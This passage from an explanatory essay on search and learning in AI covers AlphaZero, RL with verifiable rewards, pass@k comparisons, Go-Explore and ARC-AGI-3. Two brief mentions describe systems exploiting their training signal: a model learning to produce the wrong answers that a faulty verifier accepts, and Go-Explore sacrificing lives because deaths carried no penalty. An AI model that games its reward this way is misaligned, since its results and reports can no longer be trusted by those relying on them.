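A searcher can train the generator on the solutions it finds, so that the next search begins with better proposals and can solve problems that were too hard before. Search then becomes a source of the knowledge that random typing lacks. Best-of-*n* sampling and tree search with a fixed model don't do this. However many solutions they find, the next search starts from the same generator, just as a monkey that types a flawless page of *Hamlet* is no more likely to type another. People who argue that search can't substitute for intelligence usually have search with a fixed generator in mind.

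### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how. A neural network supplies the policy and the value for a Monte Carlo tree search. Its parameters start out random, so at first it knows no more about good moves than a monkey does. The program then repeats four steps:

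1. Search. Before each move, it runs 800 rounds of tree search with the current network, then picks a move with probability proportional to its number of visits.
2. Verify. It plays both sides until the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, which count as 1, 0 and −1.
3. Train. It adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the game's result more closely.
4. Repeat. It plays the next games with the improved network.

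For each position, the training step reduces

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here *v* is the value the network predicted, *z* is the actual result, $p(a)$ is the policy's probability for move *a*, and $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits that the search gave to that move.

In the earlier proof example, the policy gave steps A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search visited A twice, B three times and C never. Training on this result would push the policy towards 40%, 60% and 0%, so the next search would start with B as the most probable step and could spend more of its rounds on what follows B. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search so that it still sometimes tries moves like C.

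AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, a leading chess program whose evaluation function people had refined by hand. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28 and drew the rest, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Generating the training games took 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and training the network on those games took 64 newer ones.

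Self-play has two advantages that are hard to find elsewhere. Every game produces a result, even between players who move at random, and the opponent improves as fast as the program does, so the games never become hopeless or too easy. But the network learns a narrow skill. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### Rewards that a computer can check

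For language models, the corresponding method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model learns by trial and reward, and an automatic check determines the reward, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program's tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the availability of such checks as one reason this training became central to reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

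The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, then calculates each attempt's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the model learns to produce more of those too.

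DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained this way, made 16 attempts per question, according to Noam Brown. If one of the 16 succeeds, it has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens with the hardest problems, which the model most needs to learn from.

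### From one success in 1,000 to one in four

The model in the earlier example has an even chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right, so it solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises that chance from 50% to 87%, the model solves the problem about once in four attempts. A moderate improvement at each step has this large effect because the chances multiply across the ten steps.

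The number of attempts this takes depends on how much the model learns from each success. If the model starts with a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem and each success doubles that chance, the first success takes about 1,000 attempts, the second 500, the third 250, and so on. After eight successes and about 2,000 attempts in total, the model solves the problem once in four tries. This doesn't help someone who needs only one solution, since the first success ends the search. But if the improvement carries over to 1,000 similar problems, solving them all takes about 4,000 more attempts instead of a million. If the initial chance is one in a billion, the first success alone takes about a billion attempts.

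Doubling after each success is an assumption, and real training may need many more successes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many are needed, using very small models in a puzzle world. A key usually opens a chest, but it sometimes jams, and in a few games the lock has changed so that only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, switching to the hammer is the better choice. The models had rarely seen anyone switch, and the experiment tested whether training would teach them to.

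The best predictor of whether a training run learned to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. If the figure of 35 held for a problem solved once in 1,000 attempts, with 16 attempts per group, a run would need about 35,000 attempts for an even chance of learning. The threshold varied with model size and training settings, so this estimate is rough.

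When switching was rarer still, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made switching less common, because the key kept earning rewards. Yet at one of these levels of rarity, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when given four to eight times the budget. A behavior that looks impossible to learn may therefore only need a larger budget.

A model can also improve on a problem that it never solves in training. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle, so that obstacle gave no training signal. Its probability of switching tools on that obstacle still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other obstacles to try another tool after failures.

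### The Bitter Lesson

AlphaZero fits a general claim by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build human knowledge into their systems because it helps with the computers they have. As computing gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it outperform the others. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit. He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered.

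A reader reviewing *The Bitter Lesson* on the forum LessWrong raises the serious objection that search makes sense only within a search space, which somebody has to supply. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero no opening book or human games, but they report giving it the complete rules of each game, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games, and a network laid out to match the board. In effect, people supplied the list of options and a faultless verifier, and nobody could write down the equivalent for a new restaurant.

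The objection limits Sutton's claim without refuting it. His evidence is about which methods work best once there is something to search and a way to score it, and the record supports him on that. But choosing what to search can matter more than the search method, as Gideoni and colleagues found with the uncertainty inequality.

Language models are first trained on a huge body of human writing, and without that training a search through text would hardly ever earn a reward. Sutton can count this as learning because nobody coded the knowledge by hand, but the model is still learning from what people have discovered.

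### Trained models against their base models

In the ten-step example, the model could already solve the problem before training, though only rarely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training ever does more than make such rare solutions common. They compared the coverage (pass@k) of trained models with that of their base models, the same models before reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

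The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The table shows results for one 7-billion-parameter model over the course of training on competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
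|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can occur together. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.01%. With one attempt per problem, the average chance of solving a problem rises from 3% to 40%. With 256 attempts, it falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model rarely solves the second problem even once.

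On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, instead raised the share of problems solved at least once, at every number of attempts.

The evidence that training adds little coverage is stronger than the evidence that it reduces coverage. On MATH500, a set of easier problems, models trained with six different algorithms solved between 96.4% and 97.4% of the problems within 256 attempts, slightly more than the base model's 96.2%. The clearest losses in the table come from the longest training.

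Some of the base model's successes may be lucky guesses at short numerical answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and concludes that, by this standard, training does promote correct reasoning. But guessing can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Rewarding right answers also doesn't guarantee good reasoning, according to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

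Later experiments mostly agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their starting models. When answers had to be short, most of the change came from finishing within the length limit. When answers could be long enough, the trained models were more reliable, but problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Eight attempts are too few to show what a model can do in hundreds, and these starting models had already learned from stronger ones by distillation.

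Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same crossover with a newer 4-billion-parameter model on 120 competition problems. The trained model solved 19.8% with one attempt, compared with 10.3% for the base model, but both solved about 61% with 256 attempts. They then generated answers with the base model, substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90% of the improvement at one attempt, and the combination solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts. The trained model's choices were therefore useful even with many attempts, where its own lack of variety limited it. Each attempt takes more compute, because the combination has to run both models.

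### Combining skills and climbing in stages

Saying that a solution is "already in the base model" can mean very little, because the model gives nearly every text some chance, however small. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer. AlphaZero's first network could also have played brilliant chess by luck, but a random player with 35 legal moves each turn has about a 1 in $10^{62}$ chance of matching a grandmaster's next 40 moves. Raising that chance until strong play is routine is what people ordinarily call learning chess. The useful test is whether training makes problems solvable that no practical number of attempts would have solved before.

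*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can let a model solve problems it would almost never have solved before, by improving the simple skills it chains together. If a solution takes 60 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. If training on short problems raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it succeeds more than half the time, even though it was never rewarded for a complete solution.

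Whether models combine skills like this seems to depend on the training problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed on problems that needed two of those skills together, and almost never found a new kind of strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69% on problems made from three, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models that learned to reach a target number with arithmetic also solved larger puzzles and produced unfamiliar forms of solution.

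In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model had learned before reinforcement learning. Their arithmetic problems could be solved forwards, by applying each operation in turn, or backwards, by undoing them. On harder problems, models that started with both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95%. Models that started with only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none developed the other method.

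One remedy is to give the model the missing idea. Cai and colleagues found problems at the edge of a model's ability, had a teacher write solutions to 20 of them in each of three rounds, and trained the model on those solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The gain shows that a few examples can restart the loop of search and training, but it depended on the teacher's knowledge.

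The evidence now favours the view that training extends a model's range only under some conditions, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also suggests. Ordinary training on problems that a model sometimes solves mainly makes it more reliable. It extends the model's range when the problems combine known skills or become harder in stages, but these experiments haven't produced strategies with no basis in what the model already knew. Most of the experiments used small models and short training runs, so they don't show what the much longer runs at leading companies achieve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners who cancelled a long run after seeing no gain in coverage, also leaves open whether longer training on more varied tasks would have worked.

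AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. For a language model, somebody has to supply harder problems and a verifier that still works on them. A quick test before training is to sample a few hundred attempts at the intended problems. If some succeed, the model can train on them, but if none do, easier versions of the problems or a few worked solutions will probably help more than further training on the originals.

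## Whether attempts can be repeated

A model can attempt a mathematics problem a few hundred times using only computing time, but nobody can open the same restaurant that many times. The monkeys' formula, $1-(1-p)^N$, assumes that the searcher can make *N* as large as it likes and that a failure leaves everything unchanged. These assumptions hold only if the environment meets five conditions.

| What the search needs | Where it holds | Where it fails |
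|---|---|---|
| A reset, so that each attempt starts from the same state | A chess program sets up the position again | A negotiator can't make the other side forget the first offer |
| The same result for the same action | A program multiplies two numbers | A shop puts the same poster in its window on two different days |
| Cheap attempts | A computer guesses the password of a copied file | A company launches a rocket |
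| Survivable errors | A pilot crashes in a flight simulator | A pilot crashes an aeroplane |
| Prompt results | A software test finishes in a second | A new variety of apple tree takes years to bear fruit |

The typing monkeys have all five. Losing any one makes a search harder in a different way. If results vary by chance, for instance, one trial of each candidate is no longer enough. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher has to try each treatment on nearly 400 patients to tell one that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time.

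### Fatal errors

Suppose a robot is exploring a building, and each exploratory action has a 1% chance of destroying it. The robot lasts 100 actions on average, and its chance of surviving 500 is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

More patience doesn't help such a searcher. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that it ends the search for good. If neither happens, the searcher is back where it started, so its overall chance of success, *W*, satisfies $W = s + (1-s-d)W$, which gives

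$$W=\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

When *d* is zero, *W* is 1, as in the infinite monkey theorem. When *s* is 0.1% and *d* is 1%, *W* is only 9%, even with unlimited time. Halving *d* or doubling *s* raises *W* to 17%, so a searcher in this position should work as hard on reducing the danger as on finding the answer.

The formula applies to a single searcher. If a thousand robots each had a 9% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Evolution can continue despite fatal errors for the same reason, since the death of one animal rarely ends the species.

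### Slow and expensive tests

A searcher who runs one week-long test at a time can run about 50 in a year. The table shows how many tests are needed for a 90% chance of at least one success, assuming the outcomes are independent.

| Chance that a test succeeds | Tests needed | Time at one second each | Time at one week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 20 | 20 seconds | 5 months |
| 1% | 230 | 4 minutes | 4.4 years |
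| 0.1% | 2,300 | 38 minutes | 44 years |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 27 days | 44,000 years |

The first row comes from OpenAI's work on protein design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests checked whether the proteins attached to their intended targets. About 11% of the designs based on GPT-6.2 did so, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026). At that rate, 20 tests give a 90% chance of at least one success. A laboratory can manage 20 tests, but not the millions it would need for the same chance if only one design in a million worked.

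The assumption of independence matters because the tests covered five targets, and some were probably easier than others. Suppose designs succeed 51% of the time on one target and 1% of the time on the other four. The average is still 11%, but 20 tests on one of the difficult targets have only an 18% chance of producing a success, and a 90% chance requires 230 tests.

Laboratories can also test many designs at once. Testing twenty in one batch takes a week instead of five months, but the designer can't use the first result to improve the second design. The laboratory still has to pay for every test.

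### Brute force on Atari games

Researchers found video games convenient for studying these conditions. A computer can run an old Atari game much faster than a person can play it, and can lose and restart it any number of times. Early versions of the standard research software were also deterministic, so the same sequence of joystick movements always produced the same game.

A program known as the Brute exploited this by recording the sequences of actions it had tried and the points each had earned, then replaying the best one with occasional random changes. It didn't need to interpret what was on the screen. It wasn't strictly brute force, since it built on its best run, but nothing it learned would carry over to a slightly different game.

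*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado and colleagues, 2017) compared the Brute with two learning programs on five games, giving each program 50 million frames of play per game. On *Asterix*, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, and the learning programs averaged 4,173 and 3,501. On *Beam Rider*, it scored lowest of the three, with 1,132 points against 2,098 and 4,687. In a 2015 evaluation that used a different procedure, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

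Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions", which make the game randomly ignore the player's new choice and repeat the previous action, and the Brute failed. In the usual setting this happens one time in four, so a fixed sequence of 100 actions, each different from the one before, has about a 1 in 3 trillion chance of running as planned. A player who watches the screen can respond when a jump comes late, but a memorised sequence continues regardless. The Brute's high scores had therefore depended on the software giving the same result whenever the same actions were replayed, which most real environments don't do.

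### Returning before exploring

*Montezuma's Revenge* was hard even without randomness. The player earns no points before reaching a key, which requires climbing down a ladder, jumping onto a pole and then a platform, descending another ladder, avoiding an enemy, and climbing again. A program that presses buttons at random hardly ever completes this sequence. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, a DeepMind program that learned many Atari games from the screen, still scored zero on the game after 200 million frames.

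One remedy was to reward a program for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a program with this bonus had visited 15 of the first level's 24 rooms after 50 million frames, while the same program without it had visited two. Some of these methods measure unfamiliarity by how badly the program predicts what comes next, so random events, which are always hard to predict, keep earning the reward. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reports that one program of this kind made almost no progress once sticky actions were switched on. A version modified to separate novelty from chance still explored most of the rooms.

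Go-Explore took another route. Its first version repeated these steps:

1. Keep an archive of the different situations reached so far. For each one, store a saved copy of the game and the actions that led there.
2. Choose a situation from the archive, favouring those that look promising or little explored.
3. Load the saved game, which returns the program to that situation exactly.
4. Play at random from there for a while.
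5. Add any new situations to the archive, and replace an old entry if the new route to it is better.

Suppose a game has ten stages, and random play clears each one once in 100 tries on average. A program that starts from the beginning every time needs an average of $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, runs to finish the game. If it can save the game after each stage, it needs about 1,000. Saving preserves the program's progress, as each click did for the thief in Simon's safe example.

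*Go-Explore* (2019) reports that its method averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where ordinary tree search had scored zero. With some added knowledge about the game, such as the player's position on the screen, the method averaged 666,474 points, and its best run completed 1,441 levels. The routes it found were fixed sequences, like the Brute's, so a second phase trained a neural network to imitate them under varying conditions until the network could cope with small disturbances.

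Outside a computer, an explorer can't return to an earlier situation by loading a saved game. *First return, then explore* (2020) therefore includes a version of Go-Explore that trains a network to get back to a chosen situation by playing. In the ten-stage game, if the network gets through each completed stage 95% of the time, the search takes about 1,300 runs instead of 1,000. At 50%, most runs end before they reach anything new, and the search takes about 100,000 runs, which is still a tiny fraction of $10^{20}$. An explorer without saved games can therefore still succeed if it becomes reliable at what it already knows how to do.

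Losing a life carried no penalty, so this version also learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to the entrance of a room more quickly. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the software then stopped it from going on to the next level. The researchers prevented this by ending each training run at the first death. A search that learns where errors are survivable will make them freely, which is a reason for caution about using what it learned where an error could be fatal.

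### Putting a price on attempts

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which trying things once again carries a penalty. The games come without instructions, and players have to work out even the goal for themselves. On each turn the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it.

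A player's score on a completed level depends on how many actions it took:

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is the number that a fairly good human player needed. A cap limits the credit for beating that number. Someone who takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and someone who takes ten times as many gets 1%. Official tests also stop an agent (an AI system that acts in an environment) after five times the human number, when a finished level would earn only 4%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

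The designers left blind search possible. They accepted a level if a random player would beat it no more than once in 10,000 tries, and a computer could make that many quickly if attempts didn't count against its score. But if every try took as many actions as the human needed, success would take on average 10,000 times as many actions as the human used, for a score of 0.000001%. Restarting doesn't help either. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a reset counts as an action and returns the player only to the beginning of the current level. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent can do any amount of internal computation between actions without lowering its score.

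Simple exploration did surprisingly well on an early version. In the summer of 2025 the foundation held a competition on six preview games, three of which it kept hidden from the competitors. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives these results for the hidden games, under an earlier form of the scoring:

| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
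| Fluxonian | A language model writes code to play | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps the game and learns which moves lead forward | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps the game and tries untested actions | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |

The last agent completed more than twice as many levels as Fluxonian but scored less than half as much, because it took 23 times as many actions. ARC Prize admitted that some of the games had been "too friendly to random search".

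That agent learned nothing about the rules. As Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) explain in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, it divides each picture into single-colour blocks, which reduces thousands of possible clicks to a few dozen objects. It tries the objects that look most like buttons first. It also maps every state it has seen and what each action did there. When the current state has no untested actions left, the agent takes the shortest known route to a state that does.

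With 4,000 actions per game, this method solved 19 of the 52 levels in all six games, while random play solved nine. On the three hidden games, an agent built on GPT-4.1 solved five levels, one fewer than random play. In full eight-hour runs, the mapping agent solved 30 of the 52, but some levels had too many states to map. The method also needs a deterministic game in which everything relevant is visible, since otherwise its map would be wrong. In the competition, a small bug kept it from solving several levels. When an action reset the game, the agent failed to mark that action as tested, so it sometimes repeated the same action over and over.

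### How current models do

When the full benchmark came out, leading language models scored close to zero, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50% and GPT 5.4 at 0.20%. Eight months later, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

Much depends on what the model can remember between moves. In the standard test, it carries forward only the notes it writes. AI companies can also supply an adapter that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for GPT-6 Astra, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives later scores on the standard test.

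| Model, 2026 | Standard test | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its earlier reasoning was preserved. An agent that forgets what an action did has to repeat it, and this benchmark counts each repeat against the agent.

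GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so it can't have been solving the games by blind trial. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. More thinking also made it cheaper to run, because it finished the games in fewer moves. In the standard test, it scored 38.6% at a cost of $48,090 on its medium setting, and 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 on its maximum setting.

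The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, called the result impressive but questioned how robust the ability is and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The games don't settle that doubt, because although they penalize every action, they respond at once, let the player restart a level, and do no lasting harm. A perfect score shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar system from few trials, which is a different skill from avoiding a single disastrous mistake.

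### Practising in a model of the world

A searcher that can make only a few real attempts can first test candidates in a simulator, which predicts what each action would do. Unlike the real environment, the simulator lets the searcher start over at will, make each attempt with few resources, and survive mistakes. The searcher then makes real attempts with only the candidates that did best in the simulation.

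A simulator used this way is a verifier, so the formula for accepted answers shows how much it helps. Suppose one design in 1,000 would work, and a simulator accepts half of the good designs and 0.5% of the bad ones. About 9% of the designs it accepts will work. A laboratory that tests only accepted designs then needs about 24 real tests for a 90% chance of finding one that works, instead of about 2,300. At a week per test, that saves more than 40 years but requires about 4,400 simulations.

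AlphaZero had a perfect simulator because its programmers gave it the rules of each game. When nobody can write down the rules, a program can try to learn them from experience, producing a learned world model. Rudakov and colleagues cite several examples. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, combined a learned model with tree search and played board games and Atari games at a superhuman level without being given their rules. The Dreamer programs train on sequences of events generated by their learned models instead of searching through them. EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, averaged 194% of human performance on a set of Atari games after two hours of play on each. By comparison, DQN's 200 million frames amount to about 39 days of play.

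For ARC-AGI-3, some researchers have a language model write the world model as a program. *Schema* (2026) describes one such agent, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists others. One of these, Retrodict, records every frame and requires any proposed rule to reproduce that record before the agent takes another action in the game. Another, Tycho, checks its program against what it has seen and uses the program to plan. It scored 100% on the public games for about $3,000. That score is weaker evidence than the ones above, because anybody can study the public games beforehand. ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

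Several sets of rules may fit what an agent has seen so far. An agent that has pushed only red blocks can't know whether blue ones move. Its best next action is one whose result would differ depending on which of the remaining sets of rules is right. If the agent starts with 1,000 equally likely sets and can always find an action that rules out half of those remaining, ten actions are enough to identify the right one, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 actions on average. When the agent can make only a few trials, a failure that rules out many possibilities can be more useful than a lucky success.

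### How a model's errors grow

A learned model is never exactly right, and its errors matter more in longer plans. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 99%, and one wrong prediction ruins the plan, then a 10-step plan works 90% of the time, a 100-step plan 37% of the time, and a 500-step plan 0.7% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to the robot that risks destruction with every action.

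Where quantities vary smoothly, the result depends on what happens to earlier errors. Suppose each step adds a new error of size $\delta$ and multiplies the existing error by *g*. After *L* steps the total is

$$e_L=\delta\,\frac{g^L-1}{g-1},$$

or simply $\delta L$ if *g* is 1. Take a simulated robot arm that is wrong by 0.1 mm at each step. If old errors merely persist, the prediction is out by 5 mm after 50 steps. If they grow by 10% a step, as they might when the arm is pushing a ball that rolls away, it is out by nearly 12 cm. If they shrink by 10% a step, as they might when the arm is sliding a block along a wall, the total never exceeds 1 mm. A simulator that is good enough for one task can therefore be useless for another of the same length.

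Searching makes this problem worse because it tends to pick plans that the model rates too highly, like the racing-car settings that were best only in the simulation. A searcher can reduce the problem by preferring plans that several separately trained models all rate highly, though the models may share the same error.

The usual remedy is to plan ahead, carry out only the first few steps, observe the result, and plan again. For the rolling ball, checking every five steps keeps the error to about 0.6 mm instead of 12 cm. This works only if the agent can correct its course. When a step is irreversible, the observation comes too late, so the agent has to rely on the model's prediction and should first test the model with reversible trials that use fewer resources.

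## When options and goals are not given in advance

A simulator lets the owner of a planned restaurant try only the actions and measures of success that somebody has built into it. The typing monkeys are similarly limited, but they can still succeed because the typewriter has every key needed to type *Hamlet* and the target never changes. In an open-ended environment, the best action may be one that nobody has thought of, and the owner may change their mind about what counts as success. Some biologists and philosophers conclude that a computer search can't work at all in such an environment.

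### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make the strongest version of this case. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to someone with a goal. A screwdriver can turn screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Their argument has four steps:

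1. Nobody can write a complete list of an object's uses, because new goals and surroundings keep creating new ones.
2. One use doesn't follow from another. Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight can't deduce from this that its corners will crack a coconut.
3. A program works only with the objects, properties and rules in its own description of the world. It can recombine these but never discover a property outside them.
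4. So no program can find a truly new use. Living things can, because they have needs that make some features of the world matter to them.

A program's world has been compared to a box of Lego. The bricks allow a huge number of constructions, but their shapes fix in advance how they can fit together. Once sticky tape and a cutter are added, nobody can list the possible parts. Kauffman and Roli (2021) make the point mathematically in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, arguing that set theory doesn't apply to affordances. That would be a serious problem for any calculation about search, because the chance of success per try is a sum over the set of candidates that count as solutions, and without such a set the sum has no meaning.

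Roli and colleagues also imagine a robot that must open coconuts using only an engine block. Moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and detect that the block is hard and sharp. It can't tell that these properties matter to the task, or that the block's sliding to the left doesn't. If opening a coconut takes several such discoveries, and nothing shows progress until the nut breaks, there is "no landscape to search" and the robot can succeed only by luck.

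### A keyboard that can type every plan

Nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, but it is easy to list the movements that a particular robot can make. Suppose the robot has six motors with ten settings each and chooses new settings ten times a second. It has a million possible commands at each moment and $10^{3,600}$ possible sequences of commands in a minute. If it is physically able to crack a coconut on the engine block within a minute, some of those sequences do so, whether or not anyone has thought of that use. This is still true if the robot is given tape and a cutter, because using them also consists of movements. A new arm would add movements, but the instructions for building it can be written as text, and possible texts can be listed too.

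Text has the same property. "Crack the coconut on the corner of the engine block" is one of about $10^{73}$ strings of 51 letters and spaces. If someone writes down a use that they think no program could propose, a program could have printed the same words.

This answers the claim that no space exists, but it doesn't make the search any easier. A space that contains every plan also contains all the bad ones, and nothing in it marks the good ones. The search therefore depends on a generator to propose a sensible plan and a verifier to check whether it works. Roli and colleagues are right that the randomly moving robot is hopeless, since it has no useful generator. But a language model has learned from a great deal of writing about nuts, hammers and sharp edges, so it may suggest the corner of the block within a few attempts.

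Roli and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that designers still limit a learning program by choosing its training data and score, and that a surprising result shows only that people failed to foresee a consequence of the program's rules.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents, all using the language model Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours each with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions described the agent as curious but set no task. Every hour the objects returned to their starting places, and the agent kept only the files it had written. The agents built towers, drew patterns, played versions of basketball and bowling, and ran experiments. Six of them discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump. The researchers, who had built the simulator, had not known it allowed this. When they deleted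 every mention of the technique from one agent's files, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the island's highest point, up from 60 seconds.

The technique was implicit in the simulator's physics, but only in the sense that cracking coconuts is implicit in the physics of engine blocks, and ruling it out on those grounds would rule out human discoveries too. A better objection is that the agents' curiosity came from people, through the instructions and the model's training. It did, but a search doesn't need to come up with its own goal if somebody can give it one.

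Other parts of the argument are harder to test. Roli and colleagues say that a program's actions don't come from a history of its own internal organisation. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* is that a language model has such a history in its trained parameters and the text it has processed so far. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a later version of the case, holds that no algorithm can completely capture how living things work out what is relevant. Even if this is true, a search may not need to capture it completely, since a rough ability to tell promising steps from useless ones already avoids most of the searching.

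### A fixed score in a changing world

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, attack the score instead of the list of options. Their target is a standard way to define how well an agent does in an environment:

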